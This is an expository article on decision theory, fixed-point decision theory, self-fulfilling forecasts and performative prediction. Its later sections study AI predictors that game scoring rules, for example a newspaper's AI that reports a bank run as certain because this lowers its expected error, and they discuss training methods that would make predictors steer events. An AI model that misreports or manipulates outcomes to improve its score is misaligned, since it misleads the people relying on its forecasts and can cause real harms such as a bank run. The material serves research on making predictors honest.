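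The best-known theory of "what if" statements comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Roughly, "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. This works well for "if the match had been struck, it would have lit". But if a program's code and input logically imply that it won't take the 10, it doesn't take the 10 in any possible world. Lewis's theory then counts every statement about what would happen if it did as true. Both "if the program took the 10, it would get 10" and "if the program took the 10, it would get 0" are true, so the theory helps the agent no more than the "if" of standard logic does.

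A more useful theory would have to specify which other facts change with the output. If Andy's program returned "only B", an exact copy would presumably return it too. It is less clear what a copy with one extra line of code would return, or what a predictor that only estimates Andy's action would predict. *Embedded Agency* reports the idea that an agent should treat exact copies as fully under its control and similar agents as much less under its control, but asks how this would work. Yudkowsky deals with imperfect predictors by drawing an arrow in a diagram from Andy's calculation to the predictor's estimate. He calls this reasoning somewhat ad hoc and says such diagrams aren't obviously suited to uncertainty about mathematics.

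Observation can't settle the matter either, because rival decision theories differ mainly about the consequences of choices nobody makes. Yudkowsky replies that people who use his theory can at least test it by trying the other option once. An Andy who tried taking both boxes would get $1,000, as the theory predicts. A causal reasoner who tried taking only B would get $1 million, despite having expected the same chance of finding the money either way. This is an advantage in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor also foresees the experiment. It helps the agent with the two bills less, because its spurious proof gives it a reason never to try the 10.

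An agent can also use what it learns from its own decision. Yudkowsky describes one such proposal, made by the philosopher Ellery Eells in 1984. The agent makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence, reconsiders, and repeats the process until it reaches a stable fixed point. Suppose chewing gum protects against throat abscesses, but a gene that causes abscesses also makes people want to chew gum. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Deciding to chew is evidence that the agent has the gene, but once the agent has taken that into account, chewing is still the better choice. Yudkowsky objects that the process isn't guaranteed to end.

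### Choosing what to believe about one's own acts

Fixed-point decision theory takes this approach much further by making an agent's belief about what it will do serve as its decision. Abram Demski sets it out in *FixDT* (2023), crediting the name to Scott Garrabrant and the ideas to Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, himself and several others. If Levi is right that deliberation crowds out prediction, an agent can't decide this way.

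The theory is meant for cases where believing something affects whether it is true. The philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case in which a person about to leap across a chasm has a chance of success equal to their confidence that they will succeed. Every level of confidence is then accurate. An agent with a fixed set of initial probabilities, as in ordinary Bayesian theory, is stuck with whatever confidence it started with. It seems the person should instead be certain of success, since this belief is as accurate as any other and much better for them.

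*FixDT* replaces the starting probabilities with a function b. Its input is a probability distribution p, a complete set of probabilities that the agent might adopt. Its output is the distribution that the agent thinks would be correct if it adopted p. The agent then follows two rules:

- **Epistemic constraint:** adopt only a fixed point of b, a distribution for which b(p) = p.
- **Instrumental constraint:** among the fixed points, adopt the one with the highest expected utility.

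For the person at the chasm, b returns whatever confidence it is given, so every confidence from 0 to 1 is a fixed point and the second rule picks 1. The first rule separates the theory from wishful thinking. For Joyce's gambler, b is constant, so there is only one fixed point, and wanting the horse to win makes no difference.

If b is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point under its usual conditions. Demski admits that requiring continuity may look arbitrary. For example, the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 1/2" has the same abrupt threshold as Bob, so no continuous function can match it exactly. He replies that b describes how the agent forms its beliefs rather than the objective facts, so we can regard continuity as a limit on the agent's knowledge of itself. Requiring b to be a contraction would be too strong, because b would then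 have only one fixed point and the agent would have nothing to choose.

### A motor that runs when the robot expects it to

An agent with self-fulfilling beliefs about a chasm still has to perform ordinary acts. Demski proposes treating these acts as self-fulfilling beliefs too. If engineers connect a robot's motor to the robot's credence that the motor will run, the robot can turn the motor on by expecting it to run. The robot then needs no separate list of actions, because its actions are whichever parts of the world respond to its beliefs.

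Suppose the motor runs with probability f(p) when the robot's credence that it will run is p, where

f(p) = 1/2 + 1/2 × ∛(2p − 1).

This exaggerates whichever way the robot is leaning:

| Robot's credence that the motor will run | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it runs | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1 |

The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. If a running motor is worth 10 to the robot and a stopped one is worth 0, these fixed points have expected utilities of 0, 5 and 10. A robot that knows how its motor works will therefore adopt a credence of 1, and the motor will run.

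The same method gives a sensible answer to the five-and-ten problem, provided the agent has the right function b. "I will certainly take the 5" and "I will certainly take the 10" are both fixed points, with values of 5 and 10, so the agent adopts the second. It never divides by zero, because it compares two complete sets of beliefs instead of using one set to evaluate an act to which that set gives probability zero.

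The theory still relies on "what if" statements. The agent no longer asks what would happen if it acted differently, but it does need to know what would happen if it believed something else, which is what the function b describes. Demski assumes for the sake of argument that a true function links the agent's beliefs to reality, and he calls this assumption metaphysically questionable. For the motor, we can at least work out the function from the wiring.

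A *FixDT* agent chooses between fixed points itself, but a predictor can also make that choice. *Embedded Agency* points out that a predictor who reveals predictions can control an agent by choosing which of several self-fulfilling predictions to announce. But how the agent would respond to each prediction determines which ones are self-fulfilling, so an agent that sets its responses well can limit what the predictor can make it do.

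### Beliefs that never face a test

The robot has been using the correct function from the start. If a robot has to be told exactly how its motor responds, it gains little from not needing a list of actions, so Demski wants it to be able to discover what it controls. He is pessimistic about this, though he calls his argument a sketch, not a proof.

The robot can observe only whether the motor runs, not the probability that it would run. Suppose the robot has several hypotheses about the true function, gives each a weight, and uses the weighted average as b. After each trial, it raises the weights of hypotheses that would have moved its credence towards what happened and lowers the weights of those that would have moved it away. For instance, if its credence was 0.5 and one hypothesis put the probability at 0.25, that hypothesis gains weight when the motor doesn't run.

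Suppose one hypothesis is the true function f and a rival hypothesis is that the motor runs with probability p/2. The rival is wrong about nearly everything, but like f, it implies that a robot certain the motor won't run will be right. If the two have equal weights, a credence of 1 gives an average probability of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, so 1 is no longer a fixed point, and 0 is the only one left. The robot has to adopt it, and the motor doesn't run. Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so their weights don't change, and the same thing happens on every later trial.

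With these two functions, the rival removes every fixed point except 0 only if its weight is above 40 per cent. If its weight is 10 per cent, there is still a high fixed point at about 0.92. The robot adopts that credence, and the motor runs about 97 per cent of the time. The rival predicted 46 per cent, so it quickly loses weight. Demski's objection therefore shows that a bad hypothesis can trap the agent permanently, but not that every bad hypothesis will.

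Demski compares the trap to a trick for manipulating a futarchy, a system in which prediction markets decide policy. A trader who dislikes an option bets heavily that it would turn out badly. The option's price falls, nobody adopts it, and the trader gets the money back because the bet was never tested. Similarly, the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem gives the agent a belief about the 10 that prevents it from finding out what the 10 pays. Demski thinks Caspar Oesterheld's work on decision markets may be the best remedy for untested bets, but he has no specific proposal for combining it with *FixDT*.

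Any learner can miss a good option that it never tries. An ordinary learner can experiment with an option that it expects to be bad, as epsilon-exploration requires. A *FixDT* agent can't always do this, because the first rule forbids it to adopt a belief that is self-defeating according to its own hypotheses. The trapped robot would break that rule if it experimented with a credence of 1.

### Which fixed points an agent can learn

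The trap affects all kinds of fixed point, but Demski argues that attracting ones have an advantage. For the function f, 0 and 1 are attracting and 1/2 is repelling. If the robot's credence is 0.9, the motor runs 96 per cent of the time, so hypotheses that would have raised the credence towards 1 tend to gain weight. If the robot slightly misses 1/2 and adopts 0.51, the motor runs 64 per cent of the time, so hypotheses that would have moved the credence back to 1/2 tend to lose weight, even though 1/2 is a fixed point.

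Attracting fixed points aren't necessarily good ones. Suppose the engineers wire the motor to run with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × (2p − 1)³ instead. The fixed points are still 0, 1/2 and 1, but a credence of 0.9 now makes the motor run only 76 per cent of the time. Only 1/2 is attracting, so the robot can learn to leave the motor to chance but can't learn to turn it on or off. If the motor runs with probability p, every credence is a fixed point and none is attracting or repelling, so the robot again has very little to learn from.

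Demski considers building "friendly actuators", motors that shift the robot's credence towards the better outcome before acting on it. For example, if the robot has credence p that a motor will run, and running is better, the motor could run with probability (p + 1)/2, which has a single attracting fixed point at 1. He borrows the idea from active inference, a theory in which agents act by predicting their own movements and bias those predictions towards success. But the motor then needs information about which outcome is better. Demski objects that we might as well have the motor select the best act given the robot's beliefs, which would be ordinary decision theory again.

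In a review published with *FixDT*, the reviewer asks what is so bad about using only attracting fixed points. One of Demski's examples suggests a reason to favor this restriction. He wants to combine hypotheses that each specify only one thing, such as "event 1 has probability 1/5" and "event 1 happens exactly when event 2 does". The first changes the probability of event 1 to 1/5 and leaves everything else as close to the original as possible. The second rules out cases where the events differ. Not every fixed point of the weighted average satisfies both hypotheses, although Demski states that they all do.

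Let event 1 be a leak and event 2 an alarm, and give the hypotheses equal weights. The intended fixed point is a 20 per cent chance of a leak with an alarm and an 80 per cent chance of neither. A 10 per cent chance of a leak without an alarm and a 90 per cent chance of neither is also a fixed point, although it satisfies neither hypothesis. The first hypothesis changes these figures to 20 and 80, the second changes them to 0 and 100, and the average is 10 and 90 again. An agent that dislikes leaks would prefer this fixed point to the intended one, and would come to believe that leaks are half as likely as they are. The extra fixed point is repelling, because as soon as the agent gives any probability to a leak with an alarm, repeatedly applying the function increases that probability. The intended one is attracting, so an agent limited to attracting fixed points would avoid this mistake.

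The review also sketches how learning could work. Suppose a robot watches two lamps. It controls one of them through the function f, and the other is on or off at random with equal probability, but the robot doesn't know which is which. If it gives the two possibilities equal weights, its credence p that a particular lamp will be on must satisfy

p = 1/2 × f(p) + 1/2 × 1/2.

The solutions are about 0.32, 0.5 and 0.68. If the robot wants both lamps on, it adopts a credence of 0.68 for each. If it actually controls lamp A, then A is on about 85 per cent of the time and B only 50 per cent. These figures would be reversed if it controlled B, so the robot gives more weight to the correct hypothesis. Once that weight reaches 90 per cent, the robot can adopt a credence of about 0.93 for lamp A, and its control keeps improving. With the cubed response from earlier, 0.5 is the only solution unless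 the robot is already certain which lamp it controls, so an uncertain robot never learns which one it is.

This encouraging result depends on f being extremely steep at 1/2. Attracting fixed points at 0 and 1 are not enough to ensure that the robot can reach them. The function 3p² − 2p³ also has attracting fixed points at 0 and 1 and a repelling one at 1/2, but its slope at 1/2 is only 1.5. Averaging it with a constant 1/2 at equal weights halves the slope to 0.75 and makes 1/2 the only fixed point. Both hypotheses then predict that each lamp will be on half the time, so the robot can't tell them apart from what it sees. It avoids this only if it starts with a weight above two-thirds on the correct hypothesis.

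Demski also leaves open a more basic problem. *FixDT* allows the world to respond to the probabilities an agent adopts, but the world might also respond to the function b from which the agent chose them. The agent would then need another function to describe that response, and the world might respond to that function too.

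## Forecasters whose forecasts change the outcome

A newspaper that forecasts a run on a bank may help cause one, because readers who believe the forecast will withdraw their money. The newspaper has the same problem as a machine that predicts its own output, because the forecast affects the event. We can treat the public as a single agent with a response function f. If the newspaper reports a probability p, the run happens with probability f(p), so the report is accurate only if f(p) = p.

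The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling predictions in 1948, and a long debate followed about whether social scientists could ever make correct predictions in public. Two papers from 1954 argued that they could.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) considered forecasts of a commodity's price, while a paper by the economist Herbert Simon considered the effect of polls on elections. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that if the public's response is continuous and the outcome stays within fixed limits, there is at least one forecast that would come true if published.

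A forecaster can allow for the public's reaction to a forecast by solving f(x) = x before publishing anything, where f(x) is the outcome if the published forecast is x. This works even if a series of published corrections would never settle down. People had doubted that a public forecast could be accurate because each correction for the public's reaction would change that reaction and require another correction.

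Suppose farmers grow more wheat when they expect a higher price, and the extra wheat lowers the price. If they expect a price of E, the actual price is 12 − 0.5E. Last year's price was 10, and farmers who hear no forecast expect it again, so a secret prediction of 7 would be correct. If a forecaster published 7 and the farmers believed it, the price would be 8.5. The correct public forecast is 8, because if farmers expect 8, the price is 12 − 0.5 × 8 = 8.

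This assumes that the farmers fully believe the forecast. If they expect the average of the forecast and last year's price, publishing 8 leads them to expect 9, and the price is 7.5. The correct public forecast is then 7.6. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that every level of belief has its own fixed point, so forecasters may never find the right one even though it exists. Public forecasters need to know how much people will believe them, and private forecasters don't. Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction therefore seems too optimistic.

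Palacio-Vera's own model has two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they think will be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Everybody revises their expectations after a mistake. If enough people are hermits, the group settles into an equilibrium, and anyone who can predict its behavior privately can also predict it publicly, even without knowing how many people believe forecasts. If nearly everybody is a tracker, a correct private prediction may be impossible, but a forecaster can make a public prediction come true if everybody believes it, so the forecaster's main problem is credibility.

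Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Voters come in whole numbers

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's use of continuous variables. In an election with 1,001 voters, each candidate has only 1,002 possible vote totals, and Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to a set with gaps. The cosmologist John Barrow made the same objection in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, to explain why Simon's result seemed to conflict with Popper's and MacKay's arguments against such predictions.

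The objection to the theorem is correct, but the gaps may matter very little. Suppose 1,001 voters like underdogs, and each supports a candidate only if the forecast gives her fewer votes than the voter's own limit. The limits are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 1,000.5, so a forecast of k votes produces 1,001 − k votes. Because 1,001 is odd, no forecast is exactly right, but a forecast of 500 produces 501 votes and a forecast of 501 produces 500, so each is wrong by only one vote. With 1,000 voters and limits up to 999.5, a forecast of 500 would be exactly right.

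Now suppose all 1,001 voters have the same limit, 500.5. She gets every vote if the forecast is 500 or lower and none if it is higher, so every forecast is wrong by at least 501 votes. The electorate behaves like Bob, the rebel with a sharp threshold. Whole numbers cause a serious problem only when many voters change their minds at the same point, so continuity is a good approximation for a large electorate whose members have different limits.

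If voters prefer winners, a higher forecast never reduces the candidate's vote. The response function is therefore monotone, and the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that some whole-number forecast is exactly right, despite the gaps between whole numbers.

Aubert also thought Simon's proof was redundant, because published election forecasts have sometimes come true, and he doubted that mathematics alone could establish what is possible in society. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) similarly argues that what Simon mainly had to prove was sociological. Simon replied in the same issue of the journal, *Inquiry*, and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). His critics were right that the theorem can't establish how voters react. But it adds to the record of successful forecasts by identifying a condition under which a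 correct forecast always exists.

### Scores that reward inaccurate reports

A forecaster who knows the fixed point may still have a reason to report something else. A scoring rule is a formula for rewarding a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if an honest report gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Both definitions assume the forecast doesn't influence the outcome.

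One strictly proper rule penalises the squared error, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a report of p makes the event's probability q = 0.5p + 0.2. The expected squared error is the sum of q(1 − q), which comes from uncertainty about the event, and (p − q)², which comes from the report's inaccuracy. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls these the variance and the bias term.

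| Report p | Probability q | Error from uncertainty | Error from inaccuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The only accurate report is 0.4, the fixed point. But the total penalty is 0.2 + 0.1p, which is lowest when the forecaster reports that the event certainly won't happen (p = 0). This report is false, since the event then has a 20 per cent chance. It scores better than 0.4 because it makes the event less uncertain, which lowers the penalty by 0.08, while its inaccuracy adds only 0.04.

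In 2023, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that changing the scoring rule doesn't generally solve this problem. For any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function whose only fixed point is that probability, but for which some other report scores better. They also proved that if a sufficiently smooth response function is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions the best report is almost never a fixed point between 0 and 1.

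Forecasters can have an incentive to move away from a fixed point because a small change in the report there reduces accuracy very little. If the forecaster above lowers the report from 0.4 to 0.38, the probability becomes 0.39. The inaccuracy adds only 0.0001 to the expected error, while the lower uncertainty about the outcome subtracts 0.0021. With squared error and two outcomes, the forecaster has no such incentive at a fixed point of exactly 1/2 or at a fixed point where the response function is flat.

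Oesterheld and colleagues also give limits on how inaccurate the best report can be. Let L be the most that the event's probability can change per unit change in the report. With two outcomes and squared error, the gap between the best report p and the resulting probability is at most L × |p − 1/2|. In the example, L is 0.5 and the best report is 0, so the limit is 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.2. If a report of p instead made the probability 0.2p + 0.32, the fixed point would still be 0.4, but the best report would be about 0.367 and the resulting probability about 0.393. A false report therefore gains a forecaster little when the report has only a small effect on the probability.

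If L is below 1, the distance from the best report to the fixed point is at most the same limit divided by 1 − L. Influence can do much more damage when there are several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI system whose report p makes the probability of a bank run

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the system minimises its expected squared error, it will report that a run is certain, and the run will then happen with probability 0.946. The expected error of this report is 0.054. A report of 0.1 would have been accurate and kept the risk of a run at 10 per cent, but its expected error would have been higher, at 0.09.

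With two outcomes, better scoring rules are possible. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the principal (the person paying for the forecast) knows L, she can design a rule that brings the best report as close as desired to the probability it produces. But such a rule penalizes mistakes extremely unevenly. For L = 0.5 and a permitted gap of 0.7 percentage points, their rule penalizes a small mistake near 2/3 about 360 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar problem. If there are several fixed points, the forecaster still prefers the highest or the lowest of them.

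With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every response function with a given L. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear responses with five outcomes, using the squared-error rule, and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best report and the resulting probabilities. Because these cases were artificial, they show that the error can be substantial but not how large it would be for real forecasters. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already found that proper rules can reward manipulation in a narrower model with two outcomes, and constructed a class of rules that avoids this in that model.

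### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecaster can sometimes keep a forecast from affecting its own accuracy by predicting what will follow each possible response instead of a single outcome. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified epidemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 1/2, and many infections occur if and only if officials don't act. No single forecast is correct in this case, but the forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials do.

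This works because the forecast affects infections only through the officials' decision, so the decision screens off the forecast from the outcome. If the forecast also led people to stay home voluntarily, the conditional forecast could again change what it predicts. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when this screening holds.

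A correct conditional forecast may not get the best score. Suppose a charity can run campaign A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or campaign B, which succeeds with probability 0.25, and it runs whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 and 0.25, the charity runs A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the charity runs B and the expected error is about 0.19. The charity has chosen the worse campaign, and because A never runs, nobody discovers that the forecast for A was false. The trader who manipulates a futarchy also relies on bets that are never tested.

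Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this for every way that people might use a forecast, and they offer two remedies. The first is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. If the forecaster gets 1 when the campaign succeeds, recommending A is worth 0.5 on average and recommending B is worth 0.25. This alone doesn't reward accuracy, because forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 would also lead the charity to choose A. The charity can add an accuracy bonus of up to 0.2, which is too small to make B the better recommendation. To set the bonus, the charity needs to know roughly how much the best two options differ.

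The second remedy is to penalise only the inaccuracy. In the earlier example, this part of the error is (0.5p − 0.2)², which is lowest at the fixed point, 0.4. The principal can estimate it from repeated cases. Suppose a forecaster reports 0 ten times and the event happens twice. The squared gap between the report and the observed frequency is 0.04, and subtracting 0.2 × 0.8/9 to correct for chance leaves about 0.022. Even if the estimate is noisy, it is right on average, so an accurate report is still the forecaster's best strategy. But the method needs at least two outcomes for each response that occurs, so it can't score the forecast of a single election.

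Another possibility is to spread the influence among many forecasters. Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction market whose published forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports. A trader with a small weight can barely change the outcome, so accuracy determines most of that trader's score, and the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

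Machine-learning systems have the same problem when people act on their output. A traffic model that predicts a jam sends drivers to other roads, and engineers then train the next version on the traffic that results. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and co-authors introduced a general framework for such cases, called performative prediction. It distinguishes two kinds of model:

- **Optimal:** the model has the lowest expected error when we count its effect on the data.
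- **Stable:** no other model would have a lower expected error on the data that this model produces.

In the example with q = 0.5p + 0.2, the optimal forecast is 0 and the stable one is 0.4. A forecast of 0 isn't stable, because it makes the event happen 20 per cent of the time, and a forecast of 0.2 would fit those data better. Treutlein and Hudson prove in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a forecast is stable under a strictly proper scoring rule exactly when it is a fixed point.

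Suppose engineers repeatedly publish a forecast, collect enough data to measure the result, and retrain the model to fit it. Each new forecast is f applied to the previous one. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching 0.4. If L, the most the outcome can change per unit change in the forecast, is below 1, then f is a contraction and retraining converges from every starting point.

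Boeken and colleagues (2025) extend this to conditional forecasts. If the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast once the response is known, then with enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, one round of retraining gives correct forecasts for the responses that occurred. Further rounds shouldn't change them. When the score measures only inaccuracy, these forecasts are also optimal, so the two goals no longer conflict. But retraining can't correct a forecast for a response that nobody tries. If officials always impose distancing, the model gets no data on what happens without it.

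### Whether a predictor learns to steer

The Predict-O-Matic is an imaginary machine from a 2019 story by Abram Demski. Its designers train it only to predict accurately, and the story led to a debate about whether such a machine would start steering events. Demski's *FixDT* lets agents choose among self-fulfilling beliefs.

*Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a predictor choosing between self-fulfilling predictions would pick whichever was easier to predict in detail. Suppose Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and consults a predictor. If it forecasts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and gets her support. With a powerful enough predictor, choosing predictions this way could lead to extreme outcomes, since people who behave in very simple ways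 are easy to predict.

The author later added a note retracting this argument. Suppose the predictor forecasts a denunciation 70 per cent of the time and support 30 per cent of the time. Both forecasts come true, so the training data contain the same proportions. Training makes the predictor better at describing each outcome, but because the proportions already match, it doesn't push the predictor towards the outcome that is easier to predict. The proportions might drift by chance, and the predictor may start out favouring simpler outcomes, but neither involves choosing an outcome for its score.

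Training on historical data gives a predictor even less reason to steer events. It can't change what has already happened, so a tendency to influence events wouldn't improve its performance. Treutlein and Hudson show why training can still give little reason to steer when the forecasts do affect the data. Ordinary training adjusts the predictor to reduce the error between its forecast and the recorded outcome, treating the outcome as fixed. Programmers can impose the same restriction inside a larger calculation with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when working out how to adjust the system.

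In the example, the full expected error is 0.2 + 0.1p, so adjusting the forecast to reduce it leads to a forecast of 0. If training instead holds the probability q fixed, the slope of the error is 2(p − q), which equals p − 0.4. Training then raises any forecast below 0.4 and lowers any above it, so the forecast settles at the fixed point of 0.4. Small adjustments can also reach some fixed points that full retraining would overshoot, such as one where the slope of the response is below −1.

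This kind of training can lead to a fixed point with bad consequences, even though it doesn't select the fixed point for those consequences. In the bank-run example, a system that starts with a forecast below 0.6 will move towards 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 will move towards 0.9. Whether the bank is likely to survive could therefore depend on where the system happened to start. Treutlein and Hudson consider such systems safer if there is only one fixed point and it is harmless, or if most fixed points are harmless.

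A predictor may also find fixed points through the way it reasons, even if its training never rewarded it for doing so. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes three ways this could happen:

- **Belief in an accurate predictor:** the machine expects some predictor, possibly itself, to make a public forecast that comes true. It revises its account of the future until the forecast and the outcome agree.
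- **Nested simulations:** the machine simulates a copy of itself, which simulates another, until the innermost copy crashes. The next copy out predicts what happens after the crash, and each further copy predicts how the world would respond to the previous prediction.
- **Repeated use:** people keep asking the same question, and the machine takes its last answer into account each time.

The second and third apply the response function repeatedly, so they reach a fixed point only if that process settles. The first may not reach one either. In a later comment, the author conceded that revising the forecast might make the outcome less plausible, and that revising the outcome might make the forecast less plausible, so a search that makes only small improvements could get stuck.

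Treutlein and Hudson identify training methods that would lead forecasters to steer outcomes again. If engineers use the score as a reward, by trying different forecasts and reinforcing the ones that score best, the system in the example will learn to report 0. Even with ordinary training, engineers who train many predictors and keep those with the lowest total error may select one that influences events. The argument about ordinary training also doesn't rule out that a trained system might pursue some other goal in new situations.

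*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* suggests asking the machine what would happen if people ignored its forecast and those of any other powerful predictors. People who dislike the answer can then ask what would happen if they took a particular action. The first answer resembles a sealed prediction, because the machine works it out as if nobody would use it. But if people act on that answer, nobody will observe whether it was right.
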